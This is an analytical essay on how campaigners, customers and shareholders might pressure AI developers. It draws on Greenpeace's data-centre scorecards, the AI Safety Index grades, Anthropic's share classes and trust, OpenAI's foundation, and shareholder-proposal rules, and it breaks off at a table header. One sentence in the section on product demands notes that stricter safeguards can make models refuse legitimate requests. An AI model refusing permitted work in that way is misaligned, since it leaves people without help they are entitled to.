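AWS's commitment grade rose after it made its promise and slipped when it kept building in places that burned a lot of coal. AWS had signed contracts for several wind and solar farms, but it had also nearly doubled its capacity in Virginia, and Cook, Lee and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Clicking Clean* that its clean energy share was only 17%. By then it had disclosed a broad range for its total power demand, 500 to 650 megawatts, but its transparency grade, which counted for a fifth of the overall grade, stayed at F. AWS received a C overall.

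Amazon first set a date for its goal in September 2019, when it promised to reach 100% renewable energy by 2030. Earlier that year, Greenpeace had accused AWS of meeting only 12% of its commitment in Virginia, and more than 8,000 employees had signed an open letter demanding that Amazon cut its emissions, according to Fortune (2020). The employees probably deserve much of the credit, since Amazon had ignored Greenpeace's grades for eight years and needed its engineers. Amazon later announced that it had met the goal in 2023, by the same annual accounting that Apple and Facebook use.

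AWS's history suggests that a campaign can win without a consumer brand to threaten, but that it takes longer and gets less disclosure. The record of companies that rent out data center space supports the same conclusion. Cook and Pomerantz found them far behind the companies that consumers knew. But by 2017 one of them, Switch, which hardly any consumers had heard of, had some of the best grades in the industry. Its tenants included eBay, which had made climate promises of its own. Pressure from a customer that cares about its brand can apparently replace pressure from the public, if the customer is large enough and wants the same thing.

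### Who pays AI developers, and who could leave

OpenAI is closer to Facebook in this respect, and Anthropic is closer to AWS. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that businesses accounted for about 40% of its revenue and would reach about half by the end of the year. The rest came mainly from people paying for ChatGPT. Anthropic said in 2025 that about 80% of its revenue came from businesses. These shares may have changed since, because both companies are growing fast. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Google and Meta make most of their money from advertising, so most people who use their AI models don't pay for them.

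Customers can leave an AI developer more easily than they could leave Facebook in 2010. A ChatGPT subscriber can cancel in a minute and switch to a similar chatbot, as some did in early 2026 to protest OpenAI's dealings with the Pentagon. But most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and losing them costs OpenAI much less than losing subscribers.

Business customers matter more to Anthropic, and they do switch developers. Anthropic's third quarter was disappointing compared with its earlier growth. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to a period when its models compared poorly with those of its rivals, noting that people disliked several of them while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. The threat of losing customers is therefore real, but they usually leave because someone else has a better model. A developer that delayed a model for safety would risk losing these same customers.

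Still, some business customers could press for safety measures that help them directly. The companies that wrote to AWS wanted its energy figures partly because they couldn't report their own footprints without them. A bank or hospital that lets an AI system act on its records has a comparable need to know how often the system leaks data or exceeds its instructions. Mowshowitz lists Anthropic's terms for retaining customers' data among the problems with one of its models, which suggests that buyers already look at more than performance. Apple would be an especially interesting customer to approach because it chose Google's Gemini models in January 2026 to power Siri and has the kind of brand that Greenpeace once found useful.

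Netflix could ask AWS for clean energy without expecting its own service to get any worse. A business customer seems much less likely to ask an AI developer to stop training more capable models, because the customer would have to go without a better product, while everyone would share the reduction in catastrophic risk.

Customers can also push developers to loosen restrictions. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military use and sought defense partnerships, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Because armed forces have large budgets, a military that wants fewer restrictions on a model may influence a developer more than thousands of subscribers who want additional ones.

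### Product, price, rivals and evidence

AI developers can meet some demands, such as publishing a safety policy or protecting whistleblowers, without changing their products. Other demands would change the product. Stricter safeguards can make a model refuse legitimate requests, and a company that releases downloadable models would have to sell something different to add controls that its customers can't remove.

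Price is a bigger obstacle. Facebook could replace coal power with wind power and still run the same data center, and the replacement kept getting cheaper. Cook and Pomerantz reported that by 2014 one company had a wind contract in India that cost 11 to 13% less than grid power. An AI developer has no equivalent replacement for training a more capable model. It can make training safer at some cost, but campaigners who ask it not to train the model at all are asking it to give up the product it plans to sell next year. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI.

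Greenpeace could use rivalry between companies to get them to improve because matching Google cost Apple little. AI developers have instead used their rivals as a reason to promise less. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds, and that some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Campaigners can still praise a developer for a good testing program, but praise won't make up for the customers it loses if it pauses and a competitor doesn't.

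Finally, outsiders can read a company's policies and test its released models, but they have little way of knowing what an unreleased model can do, whether the company ran every test it should have, or who overruled whom before a launch. Building permits could help them estimate one important quantity, computing power. Greenpeace (2019) estimated AWS's power demand in Virginia from permits that an Amazon subsidiary had filed with the state, and the same method would give a rough ceiling on the computing power in an AI data center. It could not show how much of that computing power was used to train new models and how much to answer customers' questions.

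### Scorecards for AI safety

The best-known scorecard for AI developers is the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, first published it in 2024 and now publishes it about twice a year. The index's stated purpose is to make safety practices comparable and so create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Greenpeace wanted a similar effect from its coal scores.

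For the July 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents, news reports, test results and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. A safety framework is a company's published account of which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Existential safety covers whether the company has a credible plan for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's. The six areas cover 37 indicators. The experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

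| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

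(The two right-hand columns are from July 2026.)

Of the eight companies graded both times, only Meta's grade rose, and four fell. Any single change is weak evidence, though. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because its score, an average of seven people's opinions, was 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3.

Greenpeace's scorecards also contained plenty of judgment, but they centered on a physical quantity. Apple could dispute its score with its own figure, and journalists could check both. Existential safety has no unit of measurement, so a developer can't refute a D+ by disclosing a figure, and the institute can't prove that the grade is right. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also pointed out that the experts are mostly people who already worry about advanced AI. This makes them easier for a company to dismiss, even if they are right.

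Mistral, a French developer, took that course, telling Axios that the index penalizes companies that let customers download their models and add the safety controls they need. The complaint resembles the one about Greenpeace counting nuclear power as dirty. In both cases the criteria reflect the publisher's view of what a good company would do, so a company that disagrees will get a bad grade however well it carries out its own plan. But customers who can add safety controls can also remove them, which weakens Mistral's argument.

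Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey; Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that companies had shown almost no interest in taking part at first, but that the survey was now influencing their internal discussions. The rise in participation is evidence that companies care how they look in the index, but weak evidence of anything more, because filling in a questionnaire takes only a few days of someone's time and nobody outside the companies can see the discussions.

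The most visible improvement since the previous edition was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks. But the Future of Life Institute connects this with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union, and legal requirements are a better explanation for the publications than a nonprofit's grade of C-. The index may have influenced what the frameworks contain, but nobody has traced a particular change to it as clearly as Apple's disclosure can be traced to Greenpeace's overestimate.

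Trackers have the narrower job of recording whether companies do what they said they would. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares developers' published safety frameworks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, logs changes to companies' policies and followed up on a promise that 16 companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks by February 2025. One of them, xAI, met that deadline with a draft and said a revised version would follow within three months. In May 2025 the Midas Project pointed out that the three months had passed. xAI published the finished version in August. It might have done so anyway, but a missed date is much harder for a company to dispute than a low grade, which it can attribute to the grader's opinions.

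Neither kind of scorecard gives business customers the information they most need. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use. A hospital choosing between two models would learn more from test results on its own kind of work. Greenpeace's scores had a similar gap until AWS customers began asking for figures on the electricity they themselves were using. A scorecard with a short list of questions for large buyers to ask their suppliers might do more than another letter grade for the public.

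### Cheap demands and costly ones

Demands on AI developers differ enormously in what they cost and in how well outsiders can check them.

| Demand | Cost to the developer | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Staff time | Whether it exists and how specific it is |
| Publish test results for each model | Staff time, some embarrassment, and hints for rivals | Whether the results appear, but not whether they are complete |
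| Let outsiders test models before release | Possible delay and unwelcome findings | A good deal, if the testers are free to publish |
| Give a safety body power to stop a release | Loss of control for executives | The written rule, but rarely whether executives obey it |
| Delay a release | Lost sales and customers | The release date, but not what the company does with the model internally |
| Limit or pause training | Possibly its place in the market | Very little, apart from clues such as power use and chip purchases |

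The costs vary with circumstances. Outside testing, for example, costs a company much more if it finds a problem just before an important launch. Even so, the ranking conflicts with how the Future of Life Institute presents the index's advice to each company, as improvements that need relatively modest effort. For Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that advice includes restoring their old commitments to pause, which would be easy to write but could be ruinously expensive to honor.

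A company's agreement to a demand that is easy to meet is usually very weak evidence that it will agree to a difficult one, because companies will agree to something easy whether or not they care about safety. Suppose that one developer in five would accept a real limit on training, and that all of these would publish a safety framework. If nine in ten of the others would publish one too, then learning that a company has published a framework raises the chance that it would accept the limit from 20% to only about 22%.

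Developers' behavior fits this well. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published fuller frameworks during the same period in which they weakened their promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute also found that the new frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. Those are the parts that would force a company to act against its wishes. Mowshowitz finds the same split in Anthropic's plans. The company will accept outside evaluators working inside it, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

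Campaigners can reasonably reply that small promises create standards on which later demands can build. Amazon's history supports this. The line that AWS added to its website in 2014 bound it to almost nothing, but customers cited the commitment when they asked for data in 2015, and in 2019 Greenpeace could accuse the company of breaking it. After Amazon set its 2030 date, ClimateAction.tech's *Open Letter to Andy Jassy, CEO of Amazon Web Services*, from another group of customers, argued that proven ways to run data centers on renewable power already existed. The shareholder group As You Sow was still using Amazon's climate promises in *Vote Yes* (2026), which urged investors to support a resolution asking how Amazon would keep them while building so many data centers for AI.

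Something similar has begun with AI. The institute's reviewers could accuse developers of changing their standards only because the developers had put those standards in writing. Anthropic has given campaigners more to hold it to than most developers have. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, gives the company's legal purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

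Amazon's later promises got cheaper to keep as the price of renewable power fell, but a promise to hold back a powerful AI model gets more expensive as the model becomes more valuable. The developer will therefore be most tempted to break it when it matters. Small promises can probably lead to better testing and more disclosure, but there is much less reason to expect them to lead step by step to a company stopping alone.

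A campaign could get around part of this by asking a developer for something other than pausing alone. Greenpeace's grades for lobbying are a precedent. In 2017 Cook and colleagues gave AWS its best grade, a B, for supporting renewable energy policies, including the repeal of limits on wind farms in Ohio. An AI developer that says it would slow down if its competitors did can support a law that slows them all. It would give up far less by doing this than by stopping alone, and the Future of Life Institute already advises OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their public policy positions with their safety commitments. Outsiders can check at least some of a company's lobbying, because companies testify in public and must report what they spend on lobbying in Washington.

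## Who controls the votes at AI developers

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, so the public can now own part of a leading AI developer. But Anthropic warned buyers in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Outside shareholders' power to change the company depends on how many votes their shares carry and who picks the directors.

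| Company | Listed? | Who chooses the directors | Largest voting block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, since November 2026 | A trust chooses four of seven, and the founders' votes decide the other three | Seven co-founders, at least 50.1% of general votes |
| OpenAI | No, expected in the first half of 2027 | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | The foundation, through its right to appoint directors |
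| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Yes, since 2026 | Shareholders, in practice Elon Musk | Musk, about 85% |
| Meta | Yes | Shareholders, in practice Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, 60.8% |
| Alphabet, owner of Google | Yes | Shareholders, in practice Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Page and Brin, 52.9% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Shareholders, with one vote per share | Vanguard, under 10% |
| Amazon | Yes | Shareholders, with one vote per share | Jeff Bezos, under 10% |
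| Alibaba | Yes | Shareholders, but a partnership of senior managers nominates most candidates | No majority holder |
| DeepSeek | No | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | Liang, a large majority |

Microsoft and Amazon are the only American companies in the table where outside shareholders could win a vote that management opposed. Both train their own AI models, but they matter more as backers of other developers, where their shares give them little say. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, but it can't appoint OpenAI's directors. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*) and has no general vote there. An investor who won every seat on Amazon's board could change what Amazon sells to Anthropic, but couldn't vote for Anthropic's directors.

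Alibaba's shareholders can reject the partnership's board nominees, but this gives them limited control because the partnership can then appoint someone else to serve until the next annual meeting.

### Why a popular proposal can lose badly

Meta and Alphabet have ordinary shares with one vote each and another class with ten. (Alphabet also has a third class with none.) Suppose a founder owns a fraction *x* of a company's shares, all with ten votes, and everyone else's shares have one. Then:

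*founder's share of the votes = 10x ÷ (10x + 1 − x)*

The founder reaches half the votes with one-eleventh of the shares, or 9.1%. Zuckerberg's 60.8% would take about 13.4%.

Such structures are becoming common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Large investors have opposed the practice for years, but they keep buying the shares. Ritter also found that since 1980, technology companies with two classes of stock had beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class had trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that founder control improves performance, because the companies investors most want to own are also the most able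 to insist on such terms.

Shareholders at both Meta and Alphabet have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote. In 2026 the proposal got 26.5% of the vote at Meta and 31.2% at Alphabet. These look like heavy defeats, but the totals include the votes of the founders whose power the proposal would have reduced. A simple formula separates the two groups:

*overall support = (outsiders' share of votes × outsiders' support) + (insiders' share of votes × insiders' support)*

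If the founders cast all their votes against the change, the second term is zero. Outsiders held 39.2% of the votes at Meta, so the share of their votes in favor was 26.5 ÷ 39.2, or about 68%. At Alphabet they held 47.1%, and the share in favor was 31.2 ÷ 47.1, or about 66%.

Those estimates assume that everyone voted. In practice, founders vote all their shares and some outsiders don't vote, so outsiders' share of the votes cast is smaller than their share of the ownership. If only 80% of outsiders' votes were cast, Meta's outsiders would have cast 31.4 votes for every 60.8 of Zuckerberg's, and 78% of them would have had to be in favor to produce the same 26.5% support overall. For Alphabet, the figure is 75%.

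Estimates of "independent" support also depend on who counts as an insider, so two analysts can correctly report quite different figures from the same official result. Early employees and investors can own ten-vote shares too, and they may side with the founders. Suppose they held another 5% of Alphabet's votes and opposed the proposal. The remaining outsiders would have 42.1% of the votes, and their support would be 74% with full turnout or 85% with 80% turnout. If the early holders had voted in favor instead, the remaining outsiders' support would be lower than the simple estimate.

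The formula also gives the largest share of the vote that any campaign could win. With Zuckerberg opposed, a proposal at Meta can't get more than 39.2%, even if every other shareholder votes for it. At Alphabet the maximum is 47.1%. High outside support can still embarrass a board, but it doesn't necessarily show support for AI safety. Many fund managers back equal voting rights on principle, and a manager who wants more say over Meta may want it in order to raise profits.

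### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic's structure goes further than giving founders extra votes. It divides the right to profits, the general shareholder vote and the choice of directors among different holders.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
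| F, a single share | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T, a single share | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The general vote decides shareholder proposals and elects three directors. The founders' single Class F share is enough to win any such vote, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. Lichtenberg reports that the founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, so their total share of the vote is above 50.1%. If Anthropic's outside shareholders supported a proposal as strongly as Meta's supported equal voting rights, it would get at most about 34% of the total vote.

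This would change if most of the founders couldn't agree on how to vote the Class F share, because its votes would then split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. In the formula, insiders' support would equal outsiders' support, so a proposal with 60% support among Class A shares would pass with 60% overall. Outside shareholders therefore have a real chance of winning on a question that divides the founders, though the founders can remove that chance by compromising.

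The Class F share lapses once fewer than three of Anthropic's seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days. Donations don't trigger this. Each founder has pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic stock, and Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% and still keep their say over the Class F votes.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses the other four directors. Anthropic designed it to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and describes their backgrounds as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. One seat was empty at the time of the listing. The trustees at the end of October were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees can serve any number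 of one-year terms, and sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote.

The trust and the founders between them choose all seven directors, so a rival shareholder couldn't win a seat in a proxy fight. An outsider who wants to change the board must persuade the founders or a handful of trustees who don't answer to shareholders. Persuading the trustees might take little more than a good argument, but campaigners can't pressure them, at least through the market.

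The trust's power is also indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. It can therefore replace directors who approve a dangerous release but can't block the release itself. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit rule requiring executives to defer to the board on whether to release a risky model (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). He called the choice of trustees a gamble on their character and noted that the founders had helped select the first ones. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

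Outsiders also don't know exactly how the trust could be overridden. When Anthropic first described it, the company said that a large enough majority of shareholders could check the trustees, and that the required majority would grow over time (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). In October 2026, loops found no such mechanism in the company's charter and presumed that it was in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published (*Anthropic's corporate structure*). After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders could overrule the trust if employees joined them.

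Employees would have influence here that public shareholders lack. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described employees' Class E shares as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues. If Mowshowitz is right, those shares could decide a fight between the founders and the trust. A campaign that convinced a large part of Anthropic's staff might then achieve more than one that convinced every pension fund holding its stock.

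Amazon and Google, with 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, have no such vote. Their Class N shares generally become Class A shares when sold to an unrelated buyer, but the buyer then shares the same 49.9% of the votes with the other holders. Zinner notes that Anthropic's suppliers also have contracts with it, covering, for example, missed rent and the conditions for further financing. Those contracts probably give them more influence than voting shares would, although nobody has shown that a supplier has used one to press Anthropic on safety.

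The listing did give small shareholders one new power. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors who fail to do this if together they own 2% of the stock. Once a company is listed, $2 million worth is enough. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that was about 24,100 shares, which a single wealthy campaigner could buy. Such a suit would be hard to win, because courts accept almost any informed decision by directors with no personal interest in the outcome.

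### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, but its chain of control is simpler. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove every director. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, a safety committee within the foundation can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

These powers may be weaker in practice. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was hard for such people "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." A few of the foundation's directors have more distance from the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board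 meetings as a non-voting observer.

OpenAI has put off going public. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an "ill-advised moment" to do so (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). On December 1, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) narrowed the expected date to the first half of 2027. Unless OpenAI changes its structure before then, people who buy its shares won't be able to elect or remove any directors, so the listing probably won't give campaigners the contestable votes they are waiting for.

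OpenAI's history also shows the risk of relying on formal control, because its board needed employees who could leave. In November 2023 the nonprofit board used its full legal authority to dismiss Altman. He was back four days later, after most employees revolted and investors pressed for his return, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety, so nobody knows whether employees would have acted differently if the board had told them that a model was dangerous.

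Fortune (2026), in an article on a Harvard paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, counted only three companies that had ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors. They are OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board spent years fighting its owner, Unilever. Three cases are far too few to estimate how often such guardians succeed, but in none of them have the guardians yet stopped something profitable and made the decision last.

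### SpaceX and the closing of the courts

Outside shareholders have less power at SpaceX, which took over Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, than at any other listed company in the table. Musk has about 85% of the votes, so a proposal can get at most about 15% without his support. If two-thirds of outside votes supported it, it would get about 10%.

Shareholders who can't win votes sometimes go to court instead. In 2024 a Tesla investor who had owned just nine shares persuaded a Delaware judge to strike down Musk's pay package, though the state's supreme court later restored it. SpaceX's terms make a repeat much harder. Its shareholders must take their claims to arbitration, where private arbitrators hear the case and usually don't publish their decisions. SpaceX also has its legal home in Texas, which lets a listed company bar investors with less than 3% of its shares from suing directors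 on the company's behalf. Three percent of a trillion-dollar company costs $30 billion. (Texas also lets companies set high ownership thresholds for putting a proposal on the ballot.)

These terms matter more in combination than any one does alone. Alphabet's shareholders can't outvote the founders, but they can sue in open court, which can force the company to hand over internal documents. If SpaceX misled investors about the safety of xAI's models, the evidence might never become public.

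A group of public pension funds objected to SpaceX's governance in a letter in May 2026, before the company listed. They chose the time when outside investors have the most influence over a founder, because the company wants buyers for its shares. After the sale, refusing to buy only slightly reduces demand for the shares. Even before the listing, the threat of not buying was weak, because many other investors wanted shares and index funds have to buy a large company once it enters their index, regardless of its voting rules. SpaceX went ahead with the listing, with Musk firmly in control.

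### Whom founder control protects

Founder control blocks both investors who want a developer to be more careful and those who want it to move faster. Anthropic planned to give its founders extra votes to help protect them from outside shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. That pressure could come early, since The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will ask investors for patience in its first years on the stock market while it burns through billions of dollars.

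Suppose Anthropic's board held back a model for six months and the share price fell by a third. At a company with one vote per share, a hedge fund could buy a stake, promise to release the model and ask the other shareholders to elect new directors. Many would probably agree, given the appetite for AI growth in the Edelman Smithfield survey. At Anthropic the hedge fund couldn't win a board seat. Anthropic's structure also shuts out safety-minded shareholders, but this protection is a serious argument for it to anyone who wants a developer to be able to stop.

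Directors who can't be outvoted can still lose staff whose pay is in falling shares, or find it harder to raise money. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The structure also protects whatever the founders want. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is more willing to make real sacrifices for safety than its prospectus suggests. If the prospectus is the better guide, the extra votes protect a company that would have kept racing anyway.

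Founders dominate the general vote at Anthropic, Meta and xAI's owner, SpaceX, yet the Future of Life Institute's grades for the three developers range from the best in its index to the worst. Outside investors don't always push for speed. In 2022 the investment firm Altimeter asked Meta to cut its capital spending, much of which was going into AI, because it thought the company was wasting money. Zuckerberg could decide how far to comply without risking his job. If investors lose patience with the cost of data centers, Meta's outside shareholders could press it to spend less on AI for purely financial reasons, but Zuckerberg's votes would let him ignore them.

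Whether ending founder control would make a developer safer therefore depends on who would win the votes afterward. At Meta or SpaceX, safety campaigners have little to lose from equal voting, since the founders have shown little interest in their demands. At Anthropic, equal voting would shift power from a board that might one day slow the company down to shareholders who, at present, mostly want it to grow.

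## Shareholder proposals, from climate to AI

Shareholders who can't outvote a founder can still make a listed company hold a vote on their proposals. In the United States they do this under Rule 14a-8, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, first adopted in 1942. The rule requires a company to include a qualifying shareholder's proposal, at its own expense, in the voting documents it sends to every shareholder. Climate campaigners have relied on the rule for years, and some investors now use it to ask about AI. In September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish it, so they may soon lose this option.

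### How a proposal reaches the ballot

The SEC's rule, *Shareholder proposals*, allows shareholders to file a proposal if they have held at least $2,000 of a company's voting stock for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. Before the SEC tightened the rule in 2020, $2,000 held for one year was enough. According to an SEC guide to the changes, small shareholders can also no longer pool their holdings to qualify.

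The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The shareholder sends the company a proposal of at most 500 words, including any supporting argument. It must usually arrive at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's voting documents. Each person may file one proposal per meeting and must offer times to discuss it with the company.
2. The company has 14 days to point out procedural faults, and the shareholder has 14 days to fix them.
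3. A company that wants to leave the proposal out must give the SEC and the shareholder its reasons, normally at least 80 days before it files its final voting documents. The rule lists 13 acceptable grounds, and the company has to show that one applies.
4. If the proposal stays in, the company prints it, usually with a statement urging shareholders to vote against it.
5. The shareholder or a representative presents the proposal at the meeting. If neither turns up and there is no good excuse, the company can refuse that shareholder's proposals for the next two calendar years.

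State law gives the board the job of managing the company, so a proposal ordering the board to do something would generally be improper, and proposals are usually advisory instead. The Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) describes the main exception: shareholders in most states can amend a company's bylaws without the board's consent. Delaware's supreme court has held that such a bylaw may set the process by which a board makes decisions but may not dictate the decisions. A bylaw requiring the full board to vote before the company releases a risky AI model might count as process, though it would need a majority to pass.

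For AI, the most important ground for excluding a shareholder proposal is that it concerns the company's "ordinary business operations", which could describe nearly everything an AI developer does. SEC staff have traditionally made an exception for proposals that raise a significant social issue. In January 2024, for example, they refused to let Apple and Disney exclude proposals asking for reports on the companies' use of AI. They would probably have been more willing to let a company exclude a proposal to delay one particular model, because it would take a product decision away from management.

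A company can also exclude a proposal if shareholders voted on the same subject within the past three years and support in the latest vote was below 5% for a first vote, 15% for a second, or 25% for a third or later one. Founders' votes make these minimums much harder to meet. The table shows how much support a proposal needs from outside shareholders if everyone votes and the founders oppose it.

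| Votes so far | One vote per share | Anthropic | Alphabet | Meta | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 10% | 11% | 13% | 33% |
| Two | 15% | 30% | 32% | 38% | 100% |
| Three or more | 25% | 50% | 53% | 64% | Impossible |

### How a proposal can work without winning

Companies often prefer to settle before the vote, to avoid having to argue against the proposal in public and a result that could embarrass their directors. If the company offers enough, the shareholder withdraws the proposal. In 2014 ExxonMobil agreed to publish a report on the risk that climate policy posed to its oil reserves, and in return the investment firm Arjuna Capital and the shareholder group As You Sow withdrew a proposal asking for one.

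A shareholder proposal that loses a vote still shows the board how many shareholders are unhappy, and shareholders elect the directors. Kelly Poole of As You Sow said the group's proposals were meant less to win a high percentage of the vote than to signal concern and inform other investors (Raimonde, 2026, *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals*). Her proposals usually lose, so she has a reason to play down the percentage, but companies do sometimes act. Raimonde reports that shareholder campaigns prompted FedEx to review its severance policies for executives and helped persuade Netflix to put all its directors up for election every year. Illinois treasurer Michael Frerichs said in *Event Reports* (2026) that the hospital company HCA changed the charter of its board's patient safety committee in response to a proposal about low staffing.

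These concessions required little of the companies. A company could adopt a new committee charter without hiring any nurses, or publish a report on its oil reserves without extracting any less oil.

### ExxonMobil's climate vote

In the best-known climate proposal, New York State's pension fund and the Church of England's investment arm asked ExxonMobil to publish a yearly assessment of how its business would fare if governments adopted policies to limit global warming to two degrees Celsius. The proposal got about 38% of the vote in 2016. It passed in May 2017 with about 62%, against the board's advice, after large fund managers that had previously sided with management voted for it.

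The vote was advisory, but ExxonMobil said in December 2017 that it would comply, and it published its *Energy & Carbon Summary* in February 2018. The company compared its plans with several forecasts of energy use in a two-degree world and concluded that little of its oil and gas was at risk. The vote very probably caused the report, because the company had opposed the same request a year earlier and agreed to it within seven months of losing the vote.

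An effect on ExxonMobil's conduct is much harder to find. Its 2014 report had also concluded that its reserves were safe, so investors had twice won an analysis in which the company endorsed its existing plans. The same two funds then proposed that ExxonMobil set targets for cutting emissions, which came closer to asking for a change of conduct. In 2019 SEC staff let the company leave the proposal off the ballot on the ground that it would micromanage the business.

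An opinion piece in the Deccan Herald said that shareholder proposals on AI at Alphabet looked like "performative activism" because they let the company commission its own disclosures rather than leaving the job to independent researchers or regulators. Open MIC's *AI and Misinformation* describes a proposal that asked Alphabet's board for a third-party assessment of what the company could do about false information from its AI. This would have only partly addressed the criticism, because Alphabet would still have chosen and paid the assessor.

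### The record of AI proposals

Shareholders filed 12 proposals about AI at American companies in the 2024 season, 18 in 2025 and 20 in 2026, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry et al., 2026). About 90% went to a vote. None had passed by the time of the 2026 count. Support in 2026 ranged from 0% to 26%, with a median of about 10%. This was low even for social and environmental proposals, which averaged 15% and 16% across the market, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026). Corporate governance proposals averaged 34%.

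Support has fallen as the number of proposals has risen. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) found that AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta averaged 21.4% support in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Support fell partly because the biggest fund managers have backed away from social and environmental proposals in general. The proposals have also become narrower. Two of the most successful AI proposals of 2024, which won about 43% at Netflix and 37% at Apple, asked how the company used AI and what ethical guidelines it followed. Later proposals covered subjects such as military uses, data privacy and automation.

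At the three big technology companies, the most popular AI proposals in 2026 dealt with electricity and training data. The last column gives estimated support without the founders' votes, using the same method as for equal voting rights earlier and assuming that everyone voted.

| What the proposal asked for | Company | Support, 2026 | Estimated outside support |
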